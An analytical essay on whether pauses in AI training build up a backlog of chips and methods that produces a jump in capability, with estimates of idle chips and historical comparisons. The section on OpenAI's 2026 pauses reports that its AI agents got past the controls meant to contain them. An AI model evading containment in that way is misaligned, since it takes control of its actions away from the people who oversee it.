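The developer in the last example chose how to divide its chips. A government could take that choice away by forbidding training runs above a certain size, or a developer could halt its own runs for safety reasons. Both kinds of pause are hard tests of the balancing argument, because they block the chips' most demanding use but can be lifted in a day. If firms keep buying chips, hiring researchers and improving methods during a pause, they will have unused capacity ready when it ends.

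If Anyone Builds It notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this possibility in 2023 as a reason to move fast and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. His actions hardly fit the argument, because more hardware makes a future backlog larger, but the argument could still be right.

### Why little might build up

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024), a forum post, describes two claims behind the view that a pause does more harm than good. The first is that most progress on making AI safe will come from studying models close to superhuman level. The second is that the rebound after a pause will be so fast that safety researchers end up further behind than they would have been without one. The post sets the first claim aside and disputes the second.

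Suppose capability would rise by one point a year for ten years without a pause, but a pause holds it at 0 for the first nine. If it then jumps to 10 in the last year, researchers get almost no time with the models in between. The author thinks a full ten-point jump is unlikely, because capability depends on hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, such as tools for managing large training runs and enough skilled people working on the same problem. A pause lowers demand for all of these. Investors put less money into better chips and new factories, research budgets shrink, and fewer people enter the field.

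This is input balancing applied to a legal limit. The author adds that many steps have to happen in order, so working through them after a pause may take developers nearly as long as it would have without one. For example, a developer learns from each large run how to do the next, and a stock of chips can't replace that experience.

According to the post, if the last stretch before superhuman AI would take about two years without a pause, safety researchers would lose much time only if developers used up the backlog within months, or a year at most. The author doubts developers could do it that quickly.

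The post's main evidence was a shortage of AI chips in 2023. The author reasoned that if chipmakers were cautious during a boom, they would be even more cautious if their largest customers stopped buying. A commenter replied that physical limits restrict how fast anyone can build factories, and that a near-monopolist like Nvidia gains by producing less. The shortage fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence of caution. The transformer makers, who are still wary of expanding because of 2008, are a better example.

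### What continues during a partial pause

One of several critics who replied to the post accepted its logic for a complete halt to AI research but thought such a halt unrealistic. The critic thought a rule would more likely cap only the largest training runs, and expected about 90% of the overhang problem to remain under such a cap. Chipmakers would still have other customers, including gamers and companies that run existing models. Researchers would keep improving algorithms below the cap, as would hobbyists who want models to run faster on their own machines. Another critic doubted that a pause would put people off the field unless it lasted at least five years and the whole world expected it to continue for longer.

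OpenAI's spending gives some idea of who is right about chip demand. Final training runs took only about 7% of its compute spending in 2024, so banning only those runs would directly remove little demand. But much of its other research presumably prepares for the next large run, and nobody knows how much of that research would continue under a cap.

Even if none of the compute used for research moved to other work, chips would keep most of their present uses. If all five leading developers split their compute evenly between research and serving users, as OpenAI did in 2025, their research took about a fifth of the world's working AI compute. The critics are therefore probably right about demand in the first year or two. The author's case gets stronger over a longer pause. Customers have been buying more AI services partly because the models kept improving, so if the models stopped improving,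 demand for chips to run them might level off.

A cap could also change what researchers look for. A developer that expects several times more compute next year can use wasteful methods, while one stuck with the same amount has to get more out of each run. If some of the methods it finds also work well at larger sizes, the jump after the cap ends would be bigger. But developers already have good reasons to save compute, as DeepSeek did with V3, so it isn't clear why they would have left large savings undiscovered.

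A partial pause would also give newcomers time to catch up with the leaders. More firms would then be ready to start a very large run on the day the cap ended, and each would know the others were about to do the same.

### A 32,000-fold jump?

One of the critics estimated how large the jump after a three-year pause could be:

1. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card is four times as good as the 3090 at running AI models. Three more generations at that rate give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the same money buys 64 times as much compute.
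2. Algorithms have historically improved faster than hardware, so they contribute at least another factor of 64. That makes 4,096.
3. Developers become willing to spend twice as much on a single run each year, which adds a factor of 8.

The result is 32,768, which the commenter rounded to 32,000. The first factor is much too high. The 4090 came out two years after the 3090, and at that pace three years bring one and a half generations, or a factor of 8. Also, the fourfold gain is for running models, but the calculation is about training them. By Epoch AI's figure, chips improve 1.4-fold a year, which compounds to only 2.7-fold over three years.

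The commenter was right that algorithms improve faster than chips. But squaring the hardware factor carries its error into the second step. At Epoch AI's rate for pre-training, a threefold saving in compute each year, algorithms contribute a factor of 27 over three years. Even that may be too high during a pause, since researchers under a cap can't test whether a method works at the largest sizes.

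The spending factor looks reasonable, since the value of OpenAI's compute stock had been growing about 2.2-fold a year. But lead times are long, so the factor of 8 is available on the day a pause ends only if somebody has already bought the chips for another purpose and installed them close together.

| Growth over three years | The commenter's figure | At the rates above |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 64 | 2.7 |
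| Better algorithms | 64 | 27 |
| Higher spending | 8 | 8 |
| All three multiplied | 32,768 | about 590 |

The commenter's original figure is also implausible because it implies that a three-year pause would produce more progress than three years without one. It works out to 32-fold growth a year. Without a pause, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, or about 12- to 15-fold once better algorithms are included.

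A factor of 590 would still be enormous. The commenter notes that 64 is already more than the difference in compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4. But the 590 figure assumes that the pause slows nothing down. Better hardware and higher spending together give 2.8-fold growth in compute a year, slightly more than the 2.6-fold growth in the world's total capacity over the past year, when there was no pause.

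Because the factors multiply, a pause that slows all of them reduces the total far more than a pause that slows only one. If a pause halved only the logarithmic growth rate of hardware, the total would fall from 590 to about 360. If it halved all three growth rates, the total would fall to 24. According to the post, which makes the same point without numbers, a sharp jump would be much less surprising if a pause held back only one input.

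### How long people expect the pause to last

The table uses the same growth rates to show how much larger a training run could be at the end of a pause, counting better algorithms as extra compute.

| Length of pause | If nothing slows down | If all three growth rates halve |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.09 times | 1.04 times |
| Six months | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |
| One year | 8.4 times | 2.9 times |
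| Three years | 590 times | 24 times |

These are upper limits, because they assume that developers catch up completely with what the inputs allow. If developers instead resumed at the old pace from where they stopped, the pause would delay everything by its own length. The outcome would probably be somewhere in between, and closer to a pure delay if each large run depends on lessons from the one before.

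Which column applies depends largely on what firms expect. If the government announces a pause of exactly six months, a developer can order chips now that will arrive on the day it ends, so it need not slow its orders. If everyone expects the pause to be permanent, investors put their money elsewhere and researchers change careers. A long pause could therefore leave a small backlog.

The backlog would probably be largest if a government kept extending a pause that people expected to be short. After each extension, firms would still have the chips they had bought for the previous end date, and they would order more for the next one. Three years of extensions could produce a backlog close to the 590 in the table, whereas a three-year pause that everyone had believed was permanent might not reach 24.

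The way a pause ends also affects whether a jump follows. If the rule stays in force and nobody can evade it, there is no jump, however many chips there are. A developer that moves its runs to a country without the rule can release its share of the backlog early. A government that wants to end a cap without a jump can raise it in steps. Tripling the permitted size every six months, for example, would spread a 590-fold increase over about three years.

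### Pauses in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched for historical cases in several hundred graphs, drawn from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database of 135 technologies, most with cost and production figures over time. It looked for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. A match counted as an overhang only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery. It also considered technologies that a government had banned and later fully allowed again.

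The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War. Drivers set new records from 1947, but speeds rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car first set the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for the next two years. They didn't quite reach the old trend before another pause.

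Progress in optical cables paused and then fully recovered, but the pause was not imposed from outside. It happened because one new generation of cable needed three separate advances before it would work. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress without an outside pause, as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them.

American Prohibition banned the production of alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became more efficient. No usable figures were found for the cost of making alcohol before and after the ban, but Americans drank less after it than before, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in price. Similarly, supporters of nuclear power hope lighter regulation would bring construction costs back down to their 1960s level, but they don't expect costs to drop to where the falling trend of the 1960s would have taken them by now.

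AI Impacts concludes that there are no good examples of a technology progressing faster after a ban ends, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate if a government ever lifted a ban on it. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. For instance, American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under strict guidelines after a conference at Asilomar the following year. A ban can also end the excitement that draws investors and talented people to a field.

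The result of the search is less reassuring than it seems, because outside pauses are rare. A few hundred graphs that include almost none can't show much about what usually follows one. A reader of AI Impacts added that research into the technology itself limits most technologies, whereas compute may limit AI, and compute gets cheaper with or without a pause.

Record-breaking jet cars are the one partial match, and they also fit the critics' case. They account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the engines kept improving while the cars did not. AI Impacts argues that AI is different because it is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's TPUs. That difference would hold under a ban on all AI. Under a cap on only the largest training runs, the forbidden activity would be a small share of chip demand, and the comparison with jet cars would be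 much closer.

A reader commenting on a forum copy of the article *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* proposed the Washington Naval Treaty as an example. The treaty limited warships between the world wars, while aircraft improved. The reader calculated that the American carrier fleet grew 8.4-fold during the Second World War, counting a small escort carrier as 30% of a full one.

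The article found something like an overhang for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but for no other great power. The tonnage data proved unreliable, with some figures off by a factor of about ten. A naval history blogger objected in the discussion that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that without the war it would not have had more than 30 large ones in 1945, with or without the treaty. The war therefore seems to explain the size of the increase, but the improvement in aircraft is still a fair example of one input advancing while a rule holds back another.

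### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, after its AI agents got past the controls meant to contain them. It announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant part of its work on Astra were still on hold when it made the announcement.

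The second pause has also ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause that therefore began around 20 September. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

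Some of the compute evidently stayed in use during OpenAI's August pause, as one would expect if capacity can be redirected. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported, and it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to its more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company was devoting more compute to understanding how its systems reason and act. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also reports that it shifted resources towards safety.

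The pauses were far too short to test whether a backlog causes a jump. Even if nothing slows down, two weeks of growth allow a training run only 9% larger, and 11 days allow one 7% larger. Nobody could detect a gain that small in a new model's results. Also, only one company paused, so its rivals had no reason to cut their own research or chip orders.

But the pauses show that a developer can go from a halt to full training within days. As with recombinant DNA, the work resumed under stricter rules, and such rules can use more compute than a short pause saves up. OpenAI now monitors its models' activity much more closely, and estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running the models) that it monitors. If that applied to a whole training run, a cluster that could once do 120 units of work would do 100, with the other 20 going to monitoring. This loss of a sixth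 is larger than the 9% gain from two weeks of growth.

### Chip sales after the pauses

Chip sales did not dip. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 20% from the previous quarter and 103% from a year earlier. Data-centre products accounted for $107.6 billion of that, up 110% from a year earlier.

But we can't tell from those sales how customers reacted to the pauses. Because of the half-year lead time, most of that quarter's deliveries were probably ordered in the spring. If a customer had decided in August to buy less, the effect on Nvidia's revenue would appear around February 2027.

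The delay may be even longer than half a year. Nvidia's supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's stock-market filing. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter and a gross margin of 71% to 72%, which implies costs of about $37 billion. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than ten quarters. They may include more than chips, and Nvidia could probably renegotiate some of them, but commitments this large give it a strong reason to keep selling through a pause, at lower prices if necessary.

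Rental prices should react sooner than deliveries, because a customer can stop renting within weeks or months. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that a surplus had suddenly appeared in recent weeks. OpenAI had resumed training almost two months earlier, so its pauses probably didn't cause the surplus.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, gives other reasons. Anthropic had handed back chips, and SpaceX had cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by almost 30%. New curbs were also closing off Chinese companies' remote access to Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. Parekh expects the curbs to make more capacity available to American developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, at least for a while. A rule that shuts out only some users can thus free chips for others straight away, while it is still in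 force.

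## How large a jump could the existing slack cause?

Estimates of idle chips have to start from the number sold, because chipmakers publish their revenue but few owners publish how many machines they have switched on. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing its revenue from AI hardware by the average price of a chip. If Nvidia took in $30 billion in a quarter at $30,000 a chip, it sold a million chips. The real calculation is more complicated because Nvidia sells several models and bundles some into servers. For Google's chips, Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides that by a price per chip calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin.

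Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's method gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. For the older Hopper generation, Huang's total is 4 million and Epoch AI's is 4.3 million. The estimates are close for ones made from outside the company, but a 15% error could easily be as large as the slack itself, so subtracting the chips in use from the chips sold would reveal only a very large surplus.

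Counting electricity instead of chips has the same problem. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and everything else in the building. By this estimate, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. This assumes that every chip runs at full power at once, so the true need is somewhat lower.

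A matching figure for the power available to AI chips is much harder to get. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 large AI systems but still captured only 10% to 20% of existing capacity. Comparing the 30 gigawatts with the systems on public record would leave at least four-fifths of the chips unaccounted for, though most of them could be running in buildings that their owners don't advertise. The Week's *Data centers* relays a suggestion from The Wall Street Journal that even chipmakers can't accurately tell how much is being built and how much is sitting idle.

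Forecasts of power shortages don't measure how many chips are already waiting for power. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 32 gigawatts short through 2028, which is more than all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need. Most of the missing power is for chips that didn't exist by then.

### Chips on their way to a data centre

A chip counts as sold when the chipmaker records the revenue. The owner then has to install it in a rack, connect it to cooling and a network, and test the whole system. Epoch AI allows several months for this when it estimates how many chips OpenAI can use.

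Suppose installation takes three months and the total number of chips sold to date triples every year. The chips running today are the ones sold up to three months ago, when the total was 3^(−0.25), or 76%, of today's total. So 24% of all chips sold are not yet running, even though nobody has bought too many and no building is late. If the total grew by 5% a year instead, 1.2% would not yet be running.

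| Time to install a chip | Share not yet running if the total triples each year | Share not yet running if it grows 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9% | 8% |
| 3 months | 24% | 21% |
| 6 months | 42% | 38% |

Switching on these chips, which are still waiting to be installed, is how the industry's computing power grows in an ordinary month, so they can't also produce a jump on top of that growth. Installing chips faster would bring a small one-time gain. If every owner cut installation time from three months to two, the world would get one month's growth early.

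In a warehouse, chips in transit look the same as slack, so only the length of the wait tells them apart.

### Zitron's $200 billion to $300 billion

Ed Zitron, a writer known for criticizing the AI boom, has made the largest prominent estimate of idle chips. According to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026), he calculated in September that $200 billion to $300 billion worth could be in storage or without power across the industry, because companies buy hardware faster than they can get it running.

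Zitron's main evidence in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026) is about Microsoft. He had worked on the Guardian's count of 2.2 million installed chips, and he adds that they cost around $50 billion and used about 2 gigawatts of capacity. At first he couldn't tell whether the count left out OpenAI's share, but Bloomberg later gave the same 2 gigawatts for Microsoft's AI chips, out of 12 gigawatts in total. Zitron concludes that Microsoft has exaggerated its AI building programme, that most of the chips are probably in inventory, and that Nvidia's customers take years to install what they buy.

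The 2-gigawatt figure may well be right, but like the Guardian's count, it doesn't show how many chips Microsoft has bought. Ordinary servers could fill the other 10 gigawatts. Alistair Speirs, an infrastructure expert quoted by Bloomberg, said newer AI tools need more of these servers.

The claim that installation takes years is hard to reconcile with the number of chips developers were already using. If installation typically took two years, the chips running at the end of 2025 would have been sold by the end of 2023. Growth rates since then imply that those chips totaled only about 2 million H100-equivalents, but the five best-equipped developers alone used an estimated 6.1 million. The average wait must therefore be much shorter, though some chips may wait for years.

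Zitron's other arguments are also indirect. In *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, published in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he calculates that filling the American data centres listed as under active development would take more than a trillion dollars of chips. Lenders made only $178.5 billion of data-centre loans in a year, so he doubts that many of the buildings are going up. But the largest companies can pay for much of their construction without borrowing. In *where are all the data centers*, from the same newsletter, he asks why Anthropic would have rented Colossus 1, which has older chips, if gigawatts of new capacity were really opening. A shortage of running chips would explain the rental, but demand growing faster than anyone had planned would cause the same shortage even if no chips were in storage.

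SemiAnalysis's satellite-based construction forecast has barely changed, which also makes it unlikely that a huge number of chips no longer have the buildings planned for them.

Even if Zitron's total is right, much of it would be in transit. At $3 million for a rack of 72 GB300s, $200 billion to $300 billion buys 4.8 to 7.2 million chips. If each counts as much as a GB200, that is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or about 30% to 45% of the roughly 42 million sold by the third quarter of 2026. At 2.6-fold yearly growth, about 9 million of the 42 million would be in transit if installation takes three months, and 16 million if it takes six. Subtracting those in transit from the 12 to 18 million leaves between zero and about 9 million H100-equivalents of slack.

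Prices help somewhat in choosing within that range, but rents for running chips don't help much. IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry* reports that renting an H100 had become 45% more expensive since December, which the investor Chamath Palihapitiya blamed on a lack of electricity. A power shortage would raise rents for running chips while others piled up unused, so high rents rule out a glut of running chips but not a stockpile of chips without power.

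Resale prices are more informative, because a seller doesn't need power. According to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*, the data firm Silicon Data found used B200s quoted at 158% of their original price. A company with no prospect of power could have sold its chips at a large profit, and if many companies had been in that position, their sales would have brought the price down. Companies that expect power within months might still hold on. (Rents for Blackwell chips fell in late November, so the premium may have shrunk since.)

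Amazon has $18 billion of racks in storage. If each waits six months, they would hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or around 3% of the 33 million worldwide that have had at least three months to be installed. If four other companies stored as much, the share would be 17%. But the six-month wait is a guess, and nobody has shown that four other companies are doing this. About 10% therefore seems a reasonable guess for true slack. The highest figure consistent with Zitron's estimate is 9 million of the 33 million, or a little over a quarter.

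### From idle chips to months of progress

If a share s of the chips that should be running is idle, switching them all on multiplies working compute by 1/(1 − s). When compute triples every year, ordinary growth would achieve the same increase in

ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln 3 years

If a quarter of the chips are idle, for example, 75 of every 100 are running. Running all 100 would be an increase of a third, which normally takes a little over three months.

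The last column of the table converts this time into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year.

| Idle share | Increase in working compute | Equivalent time if compute triples each year | Equivalent time if it grows 2.6-fold | Most it could add to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5 weeks | 6 weeks | 1.4 points |
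| 25% | 33% | 3.1 months | 3.6 months | 4 points |
| 50% | 100% | 7.6 months | 8.7 months | 9.5 points |

The 4 points for a 25% idle share are an upper bound because they include all the progress made in three ordinary months, not just the part due to added compute. During those months developers also find better training methods, buy better data and devote more of their chips to their largest runs, none of which happens just because more chips are powered on.

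As a rough correction, the largest training runs grow about 12- to 15-fold a year if better algorithms are counted as extra compute. At that pace, a training run with a third more compute is only about six weeks ahead of the trend, which would be worth 1.7 points instead of 4.

The gain would reach even 1.7 points only if the largest run got its full share of the new chips. Many would go to serving customers, who are paying high rents for this kind of capacity. Others would run experiments. If 1% more compute adds 0.67% to research effort, as Ho and Whitfill guess, a third more compute adds about 21%. That would speed up the discovery of better methods, but the benefit would appear over the following months rather than immediately.

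### How quickly the chips could start work

Power arrives at different sites at different times, and The Information reports that many of the sites announced at several gigawatts won't reach full power for years. The 9 million H100-equivalents at the top of the range would need about 7 gigawatts, not counting cooling, if they were all GB300s. If five companies each added a gigawatt every quarter and used all of it for stored chips, clearing the backlog would still take more than four months. Microsoft has claimed a pace of one gigawatt a quarter, which Zitron disputes.

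In the meantime, the companies would have no new power for the chips that kept arriving, so those would pile up in place of the old ones. The backlog shrinks only when power grows faster than chip deliveries. A slow release is therefore more likely than a single burst, unless chip orders fall at the same time.

If the owners of the idle 25% switched it on evenly over a year, the world's working compute would grow fourfold that year instead of threefold. That would be a noticeable acceleration, but OpenAI's own compute already grew at about that pace in 2025.

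Owners have a strong reason to hurry. Huang claims that a gigawatt of AI capacity brings in about $40 billion a year, and even if the true figure is half that, each week of delay costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Still, a newly powered hall can't start useful work at once. IBTimes UK reports that GB300 racks are liquid-cooled and need networking and integration work before they run reliably. A fault in one part of a large cluster can interrupt a training run that depends on all of it, so the owner has to find such faults first.

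If testing the cluster takes one month and training the first new model takes four, about as long as Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5, training ends five months after the power comes on, and the developer still has to evaluate the model. Over those five months, ordinary purchases would raise the world's compute by 58%, compared with the 33% from the idle chips.

Chips that answer users don't have to wait for a training run. They can take on work as soon as the cluster passes its tests, so the first effects of a release would probably be lower prices and fewer limits on use. Developers could also let existing models reason for longer or run more agents at the same time. That can raise what a model achieves on hard tasks within weeks, though it is usually an expensive way to do it. (Redirectable capacity is faster still, because those chips are already running.)

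Several things could bring unused capacity into use faster. Chips that are already installed, with cooling and networking connected, and lack only power could be working days after a grid connection. A single decision could also affect many sites, for instance if a regulator approved a group of gas turbines that were ready to run. Training methods that spread work over separate clusters would let a developer use each site as it opened, instead of waiting for one huge building.

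The slack would make the largest difference if one firm held most of it. If 90 of 100 chips are running and the 10 idle ones are spread evenly among their owners, switching them on gives everyone 11% more compute, or about five weeks of growth. If a single developer instead runs 9 of the 90 and owns all 10 idle chips, its compute rises from 9 chips to 19, or about eight months of growth, while the world's total still rises by only 11%. By the rough correction for better algorithms, a training run 2.1 times as large would be worth around 4 points on the index.

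A single site can now be large enough to cause such a jump. State of AI's *COMPUTE INDEX* lists 550,000 Blackwell chips as deployed at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. That is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much compute as OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. If a site of that size were complete but had no electricity, and then got full power within a week, its owner could overtake rivals who had expected many months' warning.

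But so much idle capacity is unlikely to belong to one developer. Amazon and Microsoft, the companies known to have held chips they couldn't power, are cloud businesses with thousands of customers and would probably divide the new capacity among many of them. A developer could still get most of it at once by renting a whole site, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.
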